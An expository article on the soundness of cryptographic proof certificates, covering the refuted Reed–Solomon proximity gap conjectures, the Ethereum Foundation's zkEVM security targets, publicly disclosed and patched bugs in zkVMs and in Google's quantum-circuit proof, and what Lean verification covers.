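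Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved in 2019 that hash-based certificates remain sound when attackers can query the random function with a quantum computer, provided that the protocol has a small round-by-round soundness error ε. If a quantum attacker makes T queries to a function with λ-bit outputs, their bound on the attacker's chance of success grows as T²ε + T³/2^λ, compared with Tε + T²/2^λ for a classical attacker.

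### A certificate for today and one for an auditor in twenty years

A payment system that checks a certificate immediately only needs the certificate to be unforgeable at that time. A large quantum computer built in 2040 would not make a payment from 2026 fraudulent. With encryption, by contrast, an attacker can record a message now and decrypt it later. A pairing-based proof system is therefore still a reasonable choice for these certificates, as long as the company can replace it before such computers arrive.

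By 2046, someone may be able to forge a Groth16 certificate that passes verification for an invoice no agent ever approved, and backdate it. An auditor checking a certificate dated 2026 would then also need evidence that it existed before anyone had a suitable quantum computer, such as a public log from 2026 that contains its hash. If the hash function is still secure, nobody can have added the certificate to that log afterwards.

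The company could use a hash-based system from the start and accept the longer proofs. This protects the proofs against quantum computers, but the signatures they certify may still be forgeable. If the managers sign with elliptic-curve keys, a future forger with a quantum computer can compute their private keys from the public ones, sign an invoice in their names and generate a valid proof that the signatures are valid. The auditor still needs the log unless the signatures also resist quantum computers.

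Babbush and colleagues' own proof will also stop being reliable once a large enough quantum computer exists. They kept their circuits secret so as not to help attackers, and published a zero-knowledge proof that they have them. A program derived 9,000 test inputs by hashing the secret circuit and checked that the circuit added points on the curve correctly. A circuit that failed on one input in a hundred would pass all these tests with a probability of only about 2⁻¹³⁰. They produced the proof with a zkVM called SP1 and with Groth16, whose proofs could be forged by a somewhat larger version of the quantum computer they describe. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent group published circuits with comparable resource requirements in June 2026, so readers no longer have to rely on the proof alone.

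## Proven and conjectured security: the Reed–Solomon proximity gap results

Designers of hash-based proof systems such as FRI, STIR and WHIR have usually relied on a mathematical conjecture to calculate bits of security. In late 2025, three groups of researchers showed within two weeks that the conjecture was false in its original form. By most estimates, the resulting attacks reduce the security of deployed systems by only a few bits. The larger problem is that theorems support only about half the bits of security that many systems advertise.

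### How much one query is worth

The verifier never learns what fraction of a table's entries are wrong, so the designer picks a threshold δ and relies on a theorem or conjecture that a cheating prover's table will almost never be closer than δ to a valid one. Each query in a spot check then misses the wrong entries with probability at most 1 − δ, so it adds at least −log₂(1 − δ) bits of security. A larger δ means fewer queries, shorter proofs and faster checking.

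The rate ρ of the code sets three limits on this threshold.

- **Unique decoding**, (1 − ρ)/2. Below this distance, any table has at most one valid table near it.
- **The Johnson bound**, 1 − √ρ. Several valid tables may be near the same table, but a theorem that Selmer Johnson published in 1962 limits their number.
- **Capacity**, 1 − ρ. A larger threshold would be useless, because every table agrees with some valid one in at least a fraction ρ of its entries.

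At rate 1/2, where the table is twice as long as the data, the limits give the following numbers.

| Limit | δ | Bits per query | Bits from 100 queries | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding | 0.25 | 0.415 | about 41 | 309 |
| Johnson bound | 0.293 | 0.5 | 50 | 256 |
| Capacity | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 128 |

These figures include the error from the spot checks, but not the errors from folding or the rest of the protocol. Also, no theorem quite reaches the Johnson bound.

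In a table with 2²¹ entries, each query adds a Merkle path of 672 bytes. Using 309 queries instead of 128 therefore adds about 122 kilobytes for the first table alone. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving from the old conjecture to proven security roughly doubles proof size and checking time. The prover's work hardly changes, because it depends mainly on the rate.

The threshold appears in the security analysis but not in the software, so the same certificate can have three different security levels. A system with rate 1/2, 84 queries and 16 grinding bits has 100 bits of security if its designers assume the capacity limit, 58 at the Johnson bound and about 51 with unique decoding.

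### Why folding needs a proximity gap

In each FRI fold, the verifier sends a challenge z, and the prover combines f and g, the tables of its polynomial's even and odd parts, into f + z·g. A cheating prover hopes for a z that brings the folded table closer to a low-degree polynomial's table than f and g were.

Take the last fold, after which every entry of the table should have the same value. Let f and g be the values of X² and X modulo 7 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 4:

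f = (0, 1, 4, 2) and g = (0, 1, 2, 4).

The four entries in each table are all different, so any constant the prover claims disagrees with at least three of them. If the challenge is 6, the folded table is (0, 0, 2, 5), and a prover who claims 0 is wrong on only half of it. Every challenge from 1 to 6 makes exactly two entries equal, so six of the seven challenges raise the chance that a query misses an error from 1/4 to 1/2.

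This would be harmless in a field with 2¹²⁴ elements. Four entries form six pairs, so at most six challenges could make two entries equal, and the verifier would practically never pick one of those challenges.

Proximity gaps extend this reassurance to long tables and other codes. A code has a proximity gap at distance δ if, for any *f* and *g*, *f* + *z*·*g* is within δ of a valid table either for every challenge *z* or for fewer than *a* challenges, where *a* is much smaller than the field size *q*. FRI needs a slightly stronger property called correlated agreement. If *f* + *z*·*g* is within δ of a valid table for at least *a* challenges, then *f* and *g* must each agree with a valid table on the same set of positions, which must make up at least a fraction 1 − δ of the total. The folding error is then *a*/*q*. Some theorems allow *f* and *g* to disagree with valid tables in slightly more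 than a fraction δ of the positions, and the excess is called the proximity loss.

The error bound also depends on the list size L, the largest number of valid tables within δ of any one table. Many systems require the prover to give the value of its polynomial at a random point outside the table, to tie the prover to a single polynomial. If L polynomials are near the table, the prover can still choose among them after seeing the point. The error bound for this step grows with L².

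### The conjecture behind the advertised bits

The DEEP-FRI theorem of 2019 gave a third of a bit of security per query at rate 1/2. In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson, Dan Carmon, Yuval Ishai, Swastik Kopparty and Shubhangi Saraf raised this to almost half a bit by proving proximity gaps up to the Johnson bound. In their result, the value of a grows in proportion to n², where n is the table's length. They also conjectured that proximity gaps hold almost up to capacity, with a at most a fixed power of n times a fixed power of 1/(ρη), where η is the remaining distance to capacity. If the conjecture is true, a designer could set δ just below 1 − ρ and make a/q as small as necessary by choosing a larger field.

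Many designers relied on a simpler heuristic. StarkWare, the company that first used FRI commercially, described a "toy problem" in the documentation of its ethSTARK prover. The prover writes down a table, the verifier picks a random point α and a random value β, and the prover must use FRI to show that its polynomial equals β at α. Since β is random, the claim is almost always false. The best cheating strategy then known succeeded with probability 1/q + ρᵗ for t queries, which at rate 1/2 gives one bit of security per query.

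Ethereum's *soundcalc*, a calculator for the security of zkVMs, names OpenVM and ZisK as examples of systems that used the toy-problem heuristic. *zkvm benchmarks*, a comparison of zkVMs, lists security levels of 96 bits for Cairo, Miden and RiscZero and 100 bits for OpenVM and SP1, and notes that the levels for FRI-based systems are conjectural.

### Three refutations

Diamond and Gruen posted the first refutation, *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*, on 28 October 2025. For every exponent c, they constructed a sequence of Reed–Solomon codes in which the share of all tables that are near a valid one shrinks more slowly than n^c/q. If g is random, f + z·g is also a random table for every nonzero z, so its probability of being near a valid table equals that share. More than about n^c challenges are then exceptional. Because this holds for every c, no fixed power of n bounds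 the number of exceptional challenges.

In these codes, the rate tends to 0 and the distance to 1, while real systems use fixed rates such as 1/2 or 1/4. Diamond and Gruen suggest repairing the conjecture by restricting it to rates above some positive constant. They still warn that many deployed systems may be less secure than people had assumed.

A week later, Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures: the correlated agreement form of the 2020 conjecture, a stronger version that WHIR had relied on, and a DEEP-FRI conjecture that list sizes stay small up to capacity. They found that results already in the literature disproved the last one.

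A short count shows what goes wrong near capacity. Fill a table of n entries with random elements of the field and choose (1 − δ)n of its positions. The probability that the entries there fit a polynomial of degree below k is

q^−(1 − δ − ρ)n.

When δ is near 1/2, there are almost 2ⁿ ways to choose the positions, so the expected number of fits exceeds 1 once 1 − ρ − δ is less than about 1/log₂ q. In this band below capacity, even a random table is typically within δ of a valid one, and a cheating prover can succeed with almost any challenge. For a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, the band is about 0.008 wide.

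Expected values alone don't prove this, because a few tables could account for all the fits. A full proof also has to bound the variance. According to online notes on Crites and Stewart's paper, one of their counterexamples has δ = 1/2 and a rate just under 1/2. In that example, at least half of the nonzero challenges are exceptional, while the conjecture predicts a vanishing share in large fields. Crites and Stewart propose keeping the conjectures only for δ up to a limit called list-decoding capacity, which is below this band.

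*On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, by Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, followed on 7 November 2025. Four of its five authors had helped to make the conjecture in 2020. They refuted a weaker version, which lets *a* depend on η in any way but limits its growth to a fixed power n^τ, with the same τ for every rate. For each whole number τ, they found codes of rate 2^−(τ+2) that need about n^τ exceptional challenges or more.

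| τ | Rate | Distance δ of nearly every folded table | Least distance of the original pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 7/8 | 15/16 |

As in the example modulo 7, f and g are the values of two powers of X. The proof shows that, for many challenges z, X^u + z·X^v agrees with a low-degree polynomial at unusually many points. When τ = 2, the distance is 3/4, which is exactly the Johnson bound for rate 1/16. The number of exceptional challenges grows at most in proportion to n just below this distance, but jumps to almost n² at the bound itself.

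These counterexamples use fields in which 1 + 1 = 0 and specially chosen sets of points. Ben-Sasson and colleagues say the conjecture may still hold, even with τ = 1, for fields of prime size or for well-chosen points. They also found a much milder example in a setting closer to practice. For a field with (2³¹ − 1)⁴ elements and a rate just under 1/2, there is a pair of tables for which every folded table is at distance at most 0.5, while the pair itself is at distance at least 0.504. A cheating prover gains almost nothing from this small difference.

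### Attacks on the toy problem and on small fields

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also improved on the best known strategy for the toy problem. Suppose the prover has a table with at least q valid tables near it. After the verifier picks α and β, the probability that one of the nearby polynomials takes the value β at α is at least 1/(2n). When this happens, the prover uses that polynomial to answer, and the spot checks catch it less often than the heuristic predicts. A larger field does not reduce the 1/(2n) bound. In a certificate, the prover can grind the challenge, so it needs only about 2n tries for this to happen.

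A similar attack works on the main part of a full proof system. The prover falsely claims that values can be arranged in a circle so that each is one more than the value before it. This is impossible because going once around the circle would change the starting value. With a suitable table, the prover can still pass this part of the protocol with tables that are closer to valid ones than they should be. This happens with probability at least a constant times 1/n.

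Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, design another toy protocol that captures most of the difficulty in analysing modern hash-based systems. They give a general attack whose success probability depends on the list size. When they apply the attack to systems that compute in a small field and draw challenges from an extension of that field, they find strong attacks at parameters that real systems use.

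The earlier count helps explain why small fields are worse. Every valid table over the small field is also valid over the extension, so a random table from the small field is still close to all the same valid tables when the verifier uses the extension. For a 31-bit prime, the width of the unsafe band is therefore about 1/31, or 0.032, instead of 0.008. At rate 1/2, this lowers the largest safe δ from 0.5 to at most 0.468. Each query then adds at most 0.91 bits of security, so 100 queries give at most about 91 bits instead of 100.

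### From a refuted conjecture to a forged certificate

None of these results includes a program that forges certificates. Ben-Sasson and colleagues' attack on the toy problem needs a table with an enormous number of valid neighbours, but the proof shows only that such a table exists. Near capacity, a random table will do, but the attacker still has to find a polynomial close to it. zkSecurity points out that the best known algorithm for this works only up to the Johnson bound. In a table with a million entries, searching for the polynomial by trying sets of positions would take far longer than breaking the hash function.

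A prover with unlimited computing power could carry out the attacks, so they disprove soundness bounds that claim to cover such provers. An ordinary attacker may still be unable to carry them out. Rosa Del Mar (2026), in a digest of the debate, likewise describes them as a loss of information-theoretic security without a working exploit. A company can keep accepting certificates if it is willing to assume that finding the nearby polynomials is infeasible, but this is a new hardness assumption, different from the conjecture on which the designers based their bit count.

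Estimates of how much proofs must grow vary. *Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, another set of online notes, attributes to Diamond and Gruen the estimate that 100 bits of security at rate 1/2 requires about 103 queries instead of 100. The count above gives the same number for a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, since δ = 0.492 yields 0.977 bits per query. zkSecurity estimates that proof size and checking time increase by up to 2 to 3 per cent for systems that move to the nearest parameters not yet refuted. The notes on Crites and Stewart's paper estimate that proofs grow by 10 to 15 per cent, based on fields of at least 31 bits. Most of the disagreement probably comes from field size, since the same count gives about 110 queries for 31-bit tables.

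Kadianakis (2025) is more pessimistic, writing in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that an advertised 100 bits "might actually be 80". He gives no calculation, and a 20-bit loss exceeds the loss estimated from the count, even for 31-bit fields. In July 2026, Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi added concrete estimates of the attacks to their survey of the field, *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*.

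### What designers can prove now

The November paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues also improved the theorems. Up to the Johnson bound, the number of exceptional challenges now grows in proportion to n instead of n². For tables with 2²⁰ entries, this reduces the bound on the folding error by a factor of more than a million, or over 20 bits.

The improvement still leaves a difficult choice for systems with small fields. For two tables of 2²⁰ entries at rate 1/2 and a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, Ben-Sasson and colleagues' theorems give the following bounds for one fold.

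| Threshold δ | Bits per query | Bound on the folding error |
|---|---|---|
| just under 0.25 | 0.415 | 2⁻¹⁰⁶ |
| 0.271 | 0.456 | 2⁻⁸³ |
| 0.286 | 0.486 | 2⁻⁷⁵ |

As δ approaches the Johnson bound of 0.293, each query adds more bits of security, but the proven bound on the folding error gets weaker. To reach 100 proven bits with this field, a system must use unique decoding and make 241 queries, because at δ = 0.271 the folding step alone limits it to 83 bits. To reach 128 bits, it needs a larger field or grinding before each fold.

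Researchers have proved proximity gaps between the Johnson bound and capacity for other codes. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) shows that Reed–Solomon codes have proximity gaps up to capacity if the points at which the prover evaluates its polynomial are chosen at random. This doesn't contradict the counterexamples near capacity, because the theorem stays a fixed distance from capacity and lets the field grow. *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (Goyal, Guruswami and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds for these random codes. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves a gap up to capacity for folded Reed–Solomon codes, which group several values into each entry.

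FRI cannot simply switch to random points, because its folding needs points that pair up as x and −x at every step. The results for random points make it more plausible that some codes remain well-behaved beyond the Johnson bound, but they don't raise the proven security of any system that uses the usual points.

Chai and Fan (2026) claim in a preprint to have the first unconditional soundness theorem for FRI, STIR and WHIR above the Johnson bound. But their error per query is 1 − δ/2, which at rate 1/2 approaches 3/4 as δ approaches capacity. Each query therefore gives at most about 0.415 bits of security, which is no more than unique decoding gives and less than the Johnson bound gives.

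Progress on proximity gaps for ordinary Reed–Solomon codes will probably be slow. Crites and Stewart proved that correlated agreement with a small enough error implies a bound on the list size. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that beyond the distance at which some table has more than q valid neighbours, the folding error is at least 1/(2n), whatever the field size. Proving strong proximity gaps above the Johnson bound therefore also requires progress on list decoding, an older problem that coding theorists have studied intensively but not settled.

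### The Ethereum Foundation's targets

The Ethereum Foundation supports the development of the Ethereum blockchain, which may eventually rely on zkVMs to prove that its blocks are valid. The Foundation calls such a system a zkEVM. A forged proof could let an attacker create tokens from nothing or steal funds, so the Foundation has a strong interest in whether zkEVMs provide as many bits of security as claimed.

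By November 2025 the Ethereum Foundation had announced the million-dollar Proximity Prize for proving or disproving the conjectures. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi's survey describes the open problems relevant to the prize. In August the Foundation added a competition that anyone can enter with AI agents, described in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). Entrants try to prove a better soundness bound for one Reed–Solomon problem with fixed parameters, and the proof assistant Lean checks each proof. The goal is 128 bits of security for that problem, but reaching it would not by itself give any complete zkVM 128 bits.

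The Foundation also created soundcalc so that every zkVM team calculates its bits in the same way. The team enters its field, rate, number of queries and other parameters, and soundcalc computes the security of each component. According to Rosa Del Mar, it used to offer conjectural estimates too, but now reports only unique decoding and the Johnson bound. Kadianakis announced three milestones for zkEVM teams in December 2025:

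| Deadline | Proven bits | Largest final proof | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of February 2026 | no minimum | no limit | soundcalc covers all the system's circuits |
| end of May 2026 | 100 | 600 KiB | description of how proofs are merged, with a sketch of why this is sound |
| end of 2026 | 128 | 300 KiB | formal argument that the merging is sound |

Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, later moved the last deadline forward to early December. They also asked each team for a white paper on its whole architecture, because individually sound components can be unsound when combined.

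Proofs have to travel quickly across Ethereum's network, so their size is limited, which makes the 128-bit target much harder to meet. At rate 1/2, the Merkle paths alone for 309 queries into a table of 2²¹ entries take 203 KiB, two thirds of the limit. A lower rate, grinding or a newer protocol can reduce this. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* cites benchmarks at 128 bits in which WHIR's proofs are about half the size of those from older constructions. That would roughly offset the increase in proof size from giving up the conjecture.

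The 128-bit deadline was still two months away in early October 2026. Evidence on the 100-bit target comes mainly from companies describing their own products. Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, announced in February that Axiom's proving service would offer 100 provable bits with OpenVM 1.5.0. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* describes SP1 Hypercube as the first general-purpose hash-based zkVM that doesn't rely on proximity gap conjectures, but that claim doesn't specify a number of bits. Neither announcement shows that a system met the full May target, which also covers proof size and the argument about merging. Removing a conjecture also doesn't fix implementation bugs.

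### Whether to advertise conjectured bits

There is a reasonable case for quoting conjectured bits. All practical cryptography depends on unproven assumptions, including the collision resistance of the hash functions that these proof systems use. The theorems also cover attackers who can find any nearby polynomial instantly, which no real attacker can do. The podcast Zero Knowledge says the new results only "slightly degrade conjectural security". A team that counts only proven bits has to make its proofs about twice as long to guard against attacks nobody knows how to carry out.

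Kadianakis argues instead that proven security is the only reasonable path. He considers the security margin non-negotiable for a system that secures hundreds of billions of dollars. The Foundation still accepts a lower margin for a time. CryptoSlate interprets the 100-bit milestone as a quiet retreat from the earlier demand for 128 bits. The zkEVM book by eth-act says systems should reach 128 bits before Ethereum makes proofs mandatory, but some may run at 100 bits during the early rollout, while proofs are optional and little money is at risk.

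SHA-256 has survived more than two decades of attempts to break it, while the proximity gap conjecture stood for five years before three papers refuted it within two weeks. The repaired versions may well be true, but they are less than a year old, so a bit count that relies on them deserves less confidence than one that relies only on SHA-256. Quoting conjectured bits is defensible if the designer names the exact conjecture and gives the proven number next to it. Readers cannot tell from "100 bits" alone whether the figure is proven or conjectured.

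Suppose the payment system in the invoice example accepts certificates with 100 queries at rate 1/2 and no grinding, and gives the agent one minute to answer, enough for about 2⁴⁶ tries. If the conjectured 91 bits of security hold, the chance of a forgery is at most 2⁻⁴⁵, or about one in 35 trillion. The Johnson bound could support at most 50 bits, which would guarantee only that the chance is at most one in 16.

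## False proofs accepted by real systems, and what machine-checked proofs cover

Soundness theorems describe an ideal verifier, but a payment system runs an implementation of it. If that implementation omits one check, an agent may be able to forge a certificate in seconds, whether the parameters give 50 or 128 bits of security. Researchers have found such errors in many well-known proof systems. These errors don't refute the theorems, because either the software didn't meet the theorem's conditions or the theorem guaranteed less than users assumed.

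### Challenges that leave something out

The Fiat–Shamir transformation works only if the prover must fix each value before learning the challenge that tests it. Suppose a verifier's last check is 3 + r · v = 8 modulo 17, where v is a claimed output and r is a challenge. If v goes into the hash that produces r, changing v changes r, so a cheating prover can only keep guessing. If the programmer leaves v out, r stays the same whatever the prover claims. For r = 4, the prover solves 4v = 5, gets v = 14 and passes. A larger field doesn't help, because solving the equation still takes one division.

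In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed errors of this kind, which it named Frozen Heart, in several libraries for PLONK, Bulletproofs and an older proof of knowledge. An attacker could have used them to forge proofs of false statements. The developers of the affected PLONK libraries fixed the errors by adding the missing values to the hash. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger et al., 2024), a survey of flaws in succinct proof systems, attributes the errors to incomplete descriptions in the original papers.

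Three years later, the same mistake was still common. OtterSec reported it to six teams in late 2025, and all six have since fixed it.

| System | Values missing from the hash | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | claimed totals of its sum-checks | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | each component's total in a consistency check | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | the program, its input and output, and the final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
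| Ceno | summary values for memory reads, writes and table lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander | public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Binius64 | public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

In most of these systems, a forger only had to solve a few linear equations. Cairo-M and Ceno required slightly harder algebra. As an exercise, OtterSec invites readers to forge a proof, accepted by the old versions of Jolt and Nexus, that they know a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix took one or two lines of code.

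OtterSec gives several reasons why programmers keep making this mistake. Papers usually describe the live exchange, in which the verifier has already seen the statement, and leave the programmer to work out what to hash. Proof systems are built from modules, and whoever writes one module may assume that another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to skip values that seem harmless. Tests with an honest prover pass even when a value is missing from the hash. Some libraries reduce the risk by automatically hashing every value the verifier reads from the proof. Binius64 was built around this idea, but its public inputs reached the verifier separately from the proof and were never hashed.

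A verifier can also derive flawed challenges even when it hashes every value. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42695* describes such a flaw in Plonky3, a library that SP1 and other systems use, in versions before 0.5.3. The library did not record the length of the data it hashed, so the prover was not bound to one version of a message, and an attacker could lengthen or shorten the end of it without changing the later challenges.

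### Missing constraints

A proof system checks only the equations it receives. If a developer leaves out a necessary one, the circuit is underconstrained, meaning it accepts witnesses the intended computation would never produce.

Versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 of RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM, had this problem. Like many zkVMs, RISC Zero proves programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Many RISC-V instructions read two registers, small storage slots in the processor, and write the result to a third. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), a missing constraint let a malicious prover make the machine treat the first register's value as equal to the second's.

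Suppose the invoice program enforces the limit by checking whether 10,000 is less than the amount. The program therefore rejects an invoice for 84,000 pounds. A prover using the flaw could have made the machine compare 84,000 with itself. Since 84,000 is not less than itself, the invoice would have passed the check, and the agent would have had a certificate for it.

Christoph Hochrainer found the flaw and reported it through the company's bug bounty programme. RISC Zero rated it "Critical", paid him and added the constraint in version 2.1.0. It also had to stop verifiers from accepting proofs made for the old version, since an attacker would otherwise keep using that version. GCVE's *GHSA-g3qg-6746-3mg9* (2025) says the company disabled version 2.0 on its official verifier contracts, but developers whose applications called a verifier directly had to make the switch themselves. Some may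 have delayed, because the public record in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as "LOW" under the standard scoring scheme, and a company that installs updates in order of that score would have left this one until last.

Within two months, RISC Zero fixed another missing constraint. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54873* (2025) reports that signed division allowed several outputs for some inputs and that the circuit did not properly restrict the result of dividing by zero. Version 2.2.0 fixed both problems. *Arguzz* (2025) presents a tool that finds such bugs automatically and reports eleven bugs in three of six zkVMs. One of them, found in RISC Zero after auditors had already examined the system, earned a $50,000 bounty.

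Range checks are another common source of errors. Proof systems often split a number into smaller pieces, because it is easier to check that each piece is small. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe a case in the zkVM OpenVM. It splits a 12-bit number into a lower piece below 256 and an upper piece that should be below 16, and then checks that

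number = lower + 256 · upper.

For 4,095, the lower piece is 255 and the upper piece is 15. The equation was correct, but OpenVM didn't enforce the limit of 16 on the upper piece, so the equation had more solutions than the designers intended. A prover could use 31 as the upper piece and continue the calculation with 8,191 instead of 4,095.

The most valuable known target was Orchard, Zcash's newest type of private payment. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 Zcash disclosed a missing constraint in Orchard's double-spending check. An attacker could have used the flaw to spend the same money repeatedly and create unlimited coins in a currency then worth about $8 billion. It had survived four years of testing and audits before a security researcher found it with the help of an Anthropic AI model.

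### Verifiers that skip a check

A verifier can accept false proofs even when the prover's circuit is complete. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes three flaws in version 3 of SP1, Succinct's zkVM. The verifier relied partly on the prover's description of how it had arranged the proof. It also didn't consistently enforce a flag meant to confirm that the proof covered a finished run. In the invoice example, an agent might use such a gap to prove only the part of the program before the signature check. The third flaw was in Plonky3, which didn't fully check the polynomial values in a proof.

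LambdaClass, Aligned and 3MI Labs, three companies that work on proof systems, reported an attack that combined two of the flaws. Succinct added the missing checks in SP1 version 4 before the public disclosure. Critics still objected to how Succinct handled the disclosure, because other projects were already building on SP1.

A later version of SP1 had similar problems. The review platform Code4rena invited outside researchers to examine about 42,000 lines of that version's code in September and October 2025. Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) lists one high-severity and seven medium-severity flaws.

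The high-severity flaw was a range check in the circuit that wraps an SP1 proof in a shorter Groth16 or PLONK proof. As in OpenVM, the circuit split a number into two pieces. It checked the size of each piece but not that they added up to the number, so a cheating prover could supply two small pieces unrelated to the number. Four participants found this flaw independently. The recommended fix is to add one equation, which another function in the same file already had.

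One of the medium-severity flaws concerns recursive proofs. SP1 keeps a list of keys for the circuits it allows in recursion, and each proof contains a hash of the list it used. The verifier read this hash from the proof but didn't compare it with the hash of the approved list. An attacker could have made its own list that included a circuit with missing constraints. A payment system would make the same mistake if it checked a certificate with whatever key the agent sent. The recommended fix is again to add one comparison.

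Some of the remaining flaws let an attacker crash the verifier with malformed data, and others make it reject valid proofs, but none allow forgery. A payment system that crashes on a bad certificate still needs a safe response, because an operator who turns off the check to keep payments moving removes the protection.

### A valid proof about a faulty program

In April 2026, Trail of Bits forged a proof of an apparent breakthrough in quantum computing without breaking the proof system. It targeted a zero-knowledge proof that Babbush and colleagues at Google had made with SP1 to support claims about their secret quantum circuits. Google's program tested a circuit and counted its operations and qubits.

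Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a proof with better figures than both of Google's circuits. Google's original verification code accepts this proof under the same key.

| | Google's circuit with fewer gates | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
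| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Two errors in Google's program made this possible. First, the program loaded the secret circuit without checking that the data were well formed. An operation with an invalid type number could run without being counted, so the program reported zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used nearly six million. Second, the program didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. This let a circuit erase a qubit, which a real quantum circuit of this kind cannot do because its steps must be reversible.

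SP1 and Groth16 worked as designed. The proof correctly showed that Google's program, given some input, had output a count of zero Toffoli gates. Readers had assumed that the program would output a given count only for a circuit with that many gates. A count of zero looks suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have produced any more plausible count in the same way, and the proof would have been indistinguishable from an honest one.

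Trail of Bits reported the errors to Google, which patched the program. The errors don't affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits could find the errors because Google had published the program and instructions for using it.

The invoice program is exposed to the same risk. The agent supplies the program's witness, which includes the supplier's entry and the managers' signatures. If a malformed entry makes the program skip the signature check, the agent can get a valid certificate without any signatures. Knowledge soundness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the agent knows a witness the program accepts, and the program accepts the one with the malformed entry. A policy program should therefore treat its private inputs as untrusted data.

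### What the counts include

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues collected 141 flaws from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and several bug trackers, covering 2018 to 2024. They found that developers struggle most with writing correct circuits, partly because many tools make them manage individual equations by hand. Ordinary programming errors, such as unchecked inputs and overflowing numbers, also occur throughout these systems. Errors in the proof systems themselves are critical but often overlooked.

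The figure of 141 can't tell us how likely a given system is to have a flaw, because the collection doesn't count the systems that experts examined and found sound. The count also depends on what people choose to inspect and publish. Clients decide which parts auditors see, and Veil's auditors never examined the contract that had the faulty setup. A company may keep an audit private or fix a bug without announcing it. Researchers who know one type of error look for more of the same, as OtterSec did, so that type becomes prominent in the record. AI models may now find many flaws in old code, like the one in Orchard, which would raise the count even if new code is no worse than before.

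Successful attacks are even harder to count. Nobody has publicly reported malicious use of the flaws described above, though nobody could be sure there was none in a private system such as Zcash. zkSecurity counted no malicious theft of a million dollars or more, but *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) cites one of about 2.1 million dollars from the payment service Aztec Connect.

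Kolozyan and colleagues also tested whether six automatic tools could find 70 real bugs in programs written in Circom, a popular language for circuits. Together, the tools found 32 of the bugs (46 per cent) when given the faulty code in isolation, but only 11 of 56 (20 per cent) when given complete projects, partly because they ran out of time or couldn't process the code. In isolated code, they caught every bug in which a program computes a value and never constrains it, but no errors in the design of a circuit. An automatic scan therefore works best on simple omissions and is little help in checking whether a circuit expresses the right policy.

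### What a Lean theorem about a circuit states

Testing can't rule out a missing constraint, because a test reveals one only if it includes a dishonest witness that exploits it. A machine-checked proof can cover every witness. The developer states the theorem in a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof.

For a zkVM, one theorem of this kind proves only part of the argument that an accepted certificate implies a valid invoice. The whole argument has four parts.

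1. The verifier accepted, so the prover knows a witness that satisfies the constraints. This depends on the soundness error and the cryptographic assumptions.
2. The constraints for each instruction hold, so the machine carried out that instruction correctly.
3. The instructions fit together into one run. For example, each value read from memory is the last value written there.
4. The program accepts only invoices that follow the policy.

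In October 2025, Succinct and the company Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 Hypercube, the newest version of SP1, in Lean. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) examines these proofs for the Ethereum Foundation. The proofs cover only whether SP1 carries out individual instructions correctly.

SP1 records each addition in a row of 34 numbers. Put into words, the theorem for the ADD instruction considers any such row and any state s of the processor. It assumes that

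- the row satisfies all of SP1's constraints for ADD,
- the row records a real instruction and is not just padding, and
- the row's entries match the registers in s.

It concludes that carrying out ADD on s according to the official RISC-V specification gives exactly the state that SP1 reaches from the row.

Each entry can take about 2³¹ values, so there are roughly 10³¹⁷ possible rows, and the theorem covers all of them. An error like the one in RISC Zero would make the theorem false, and Lean wouldn't accept a proof of it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that SP1 can always prove a correct addition, so an honest prover might still fail.

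### Axioms, gaps and a theorem about nothing

Lean accepts axioms without proof, and the SP1 proofs contain four. One is that a channel between the simulated processor and its host computer is switched off. Another is that SP1's own memory protection is off. When memory protection is on, the constraints no longer force every instruction to come from the approved program, so the theorems don't cover that setting.

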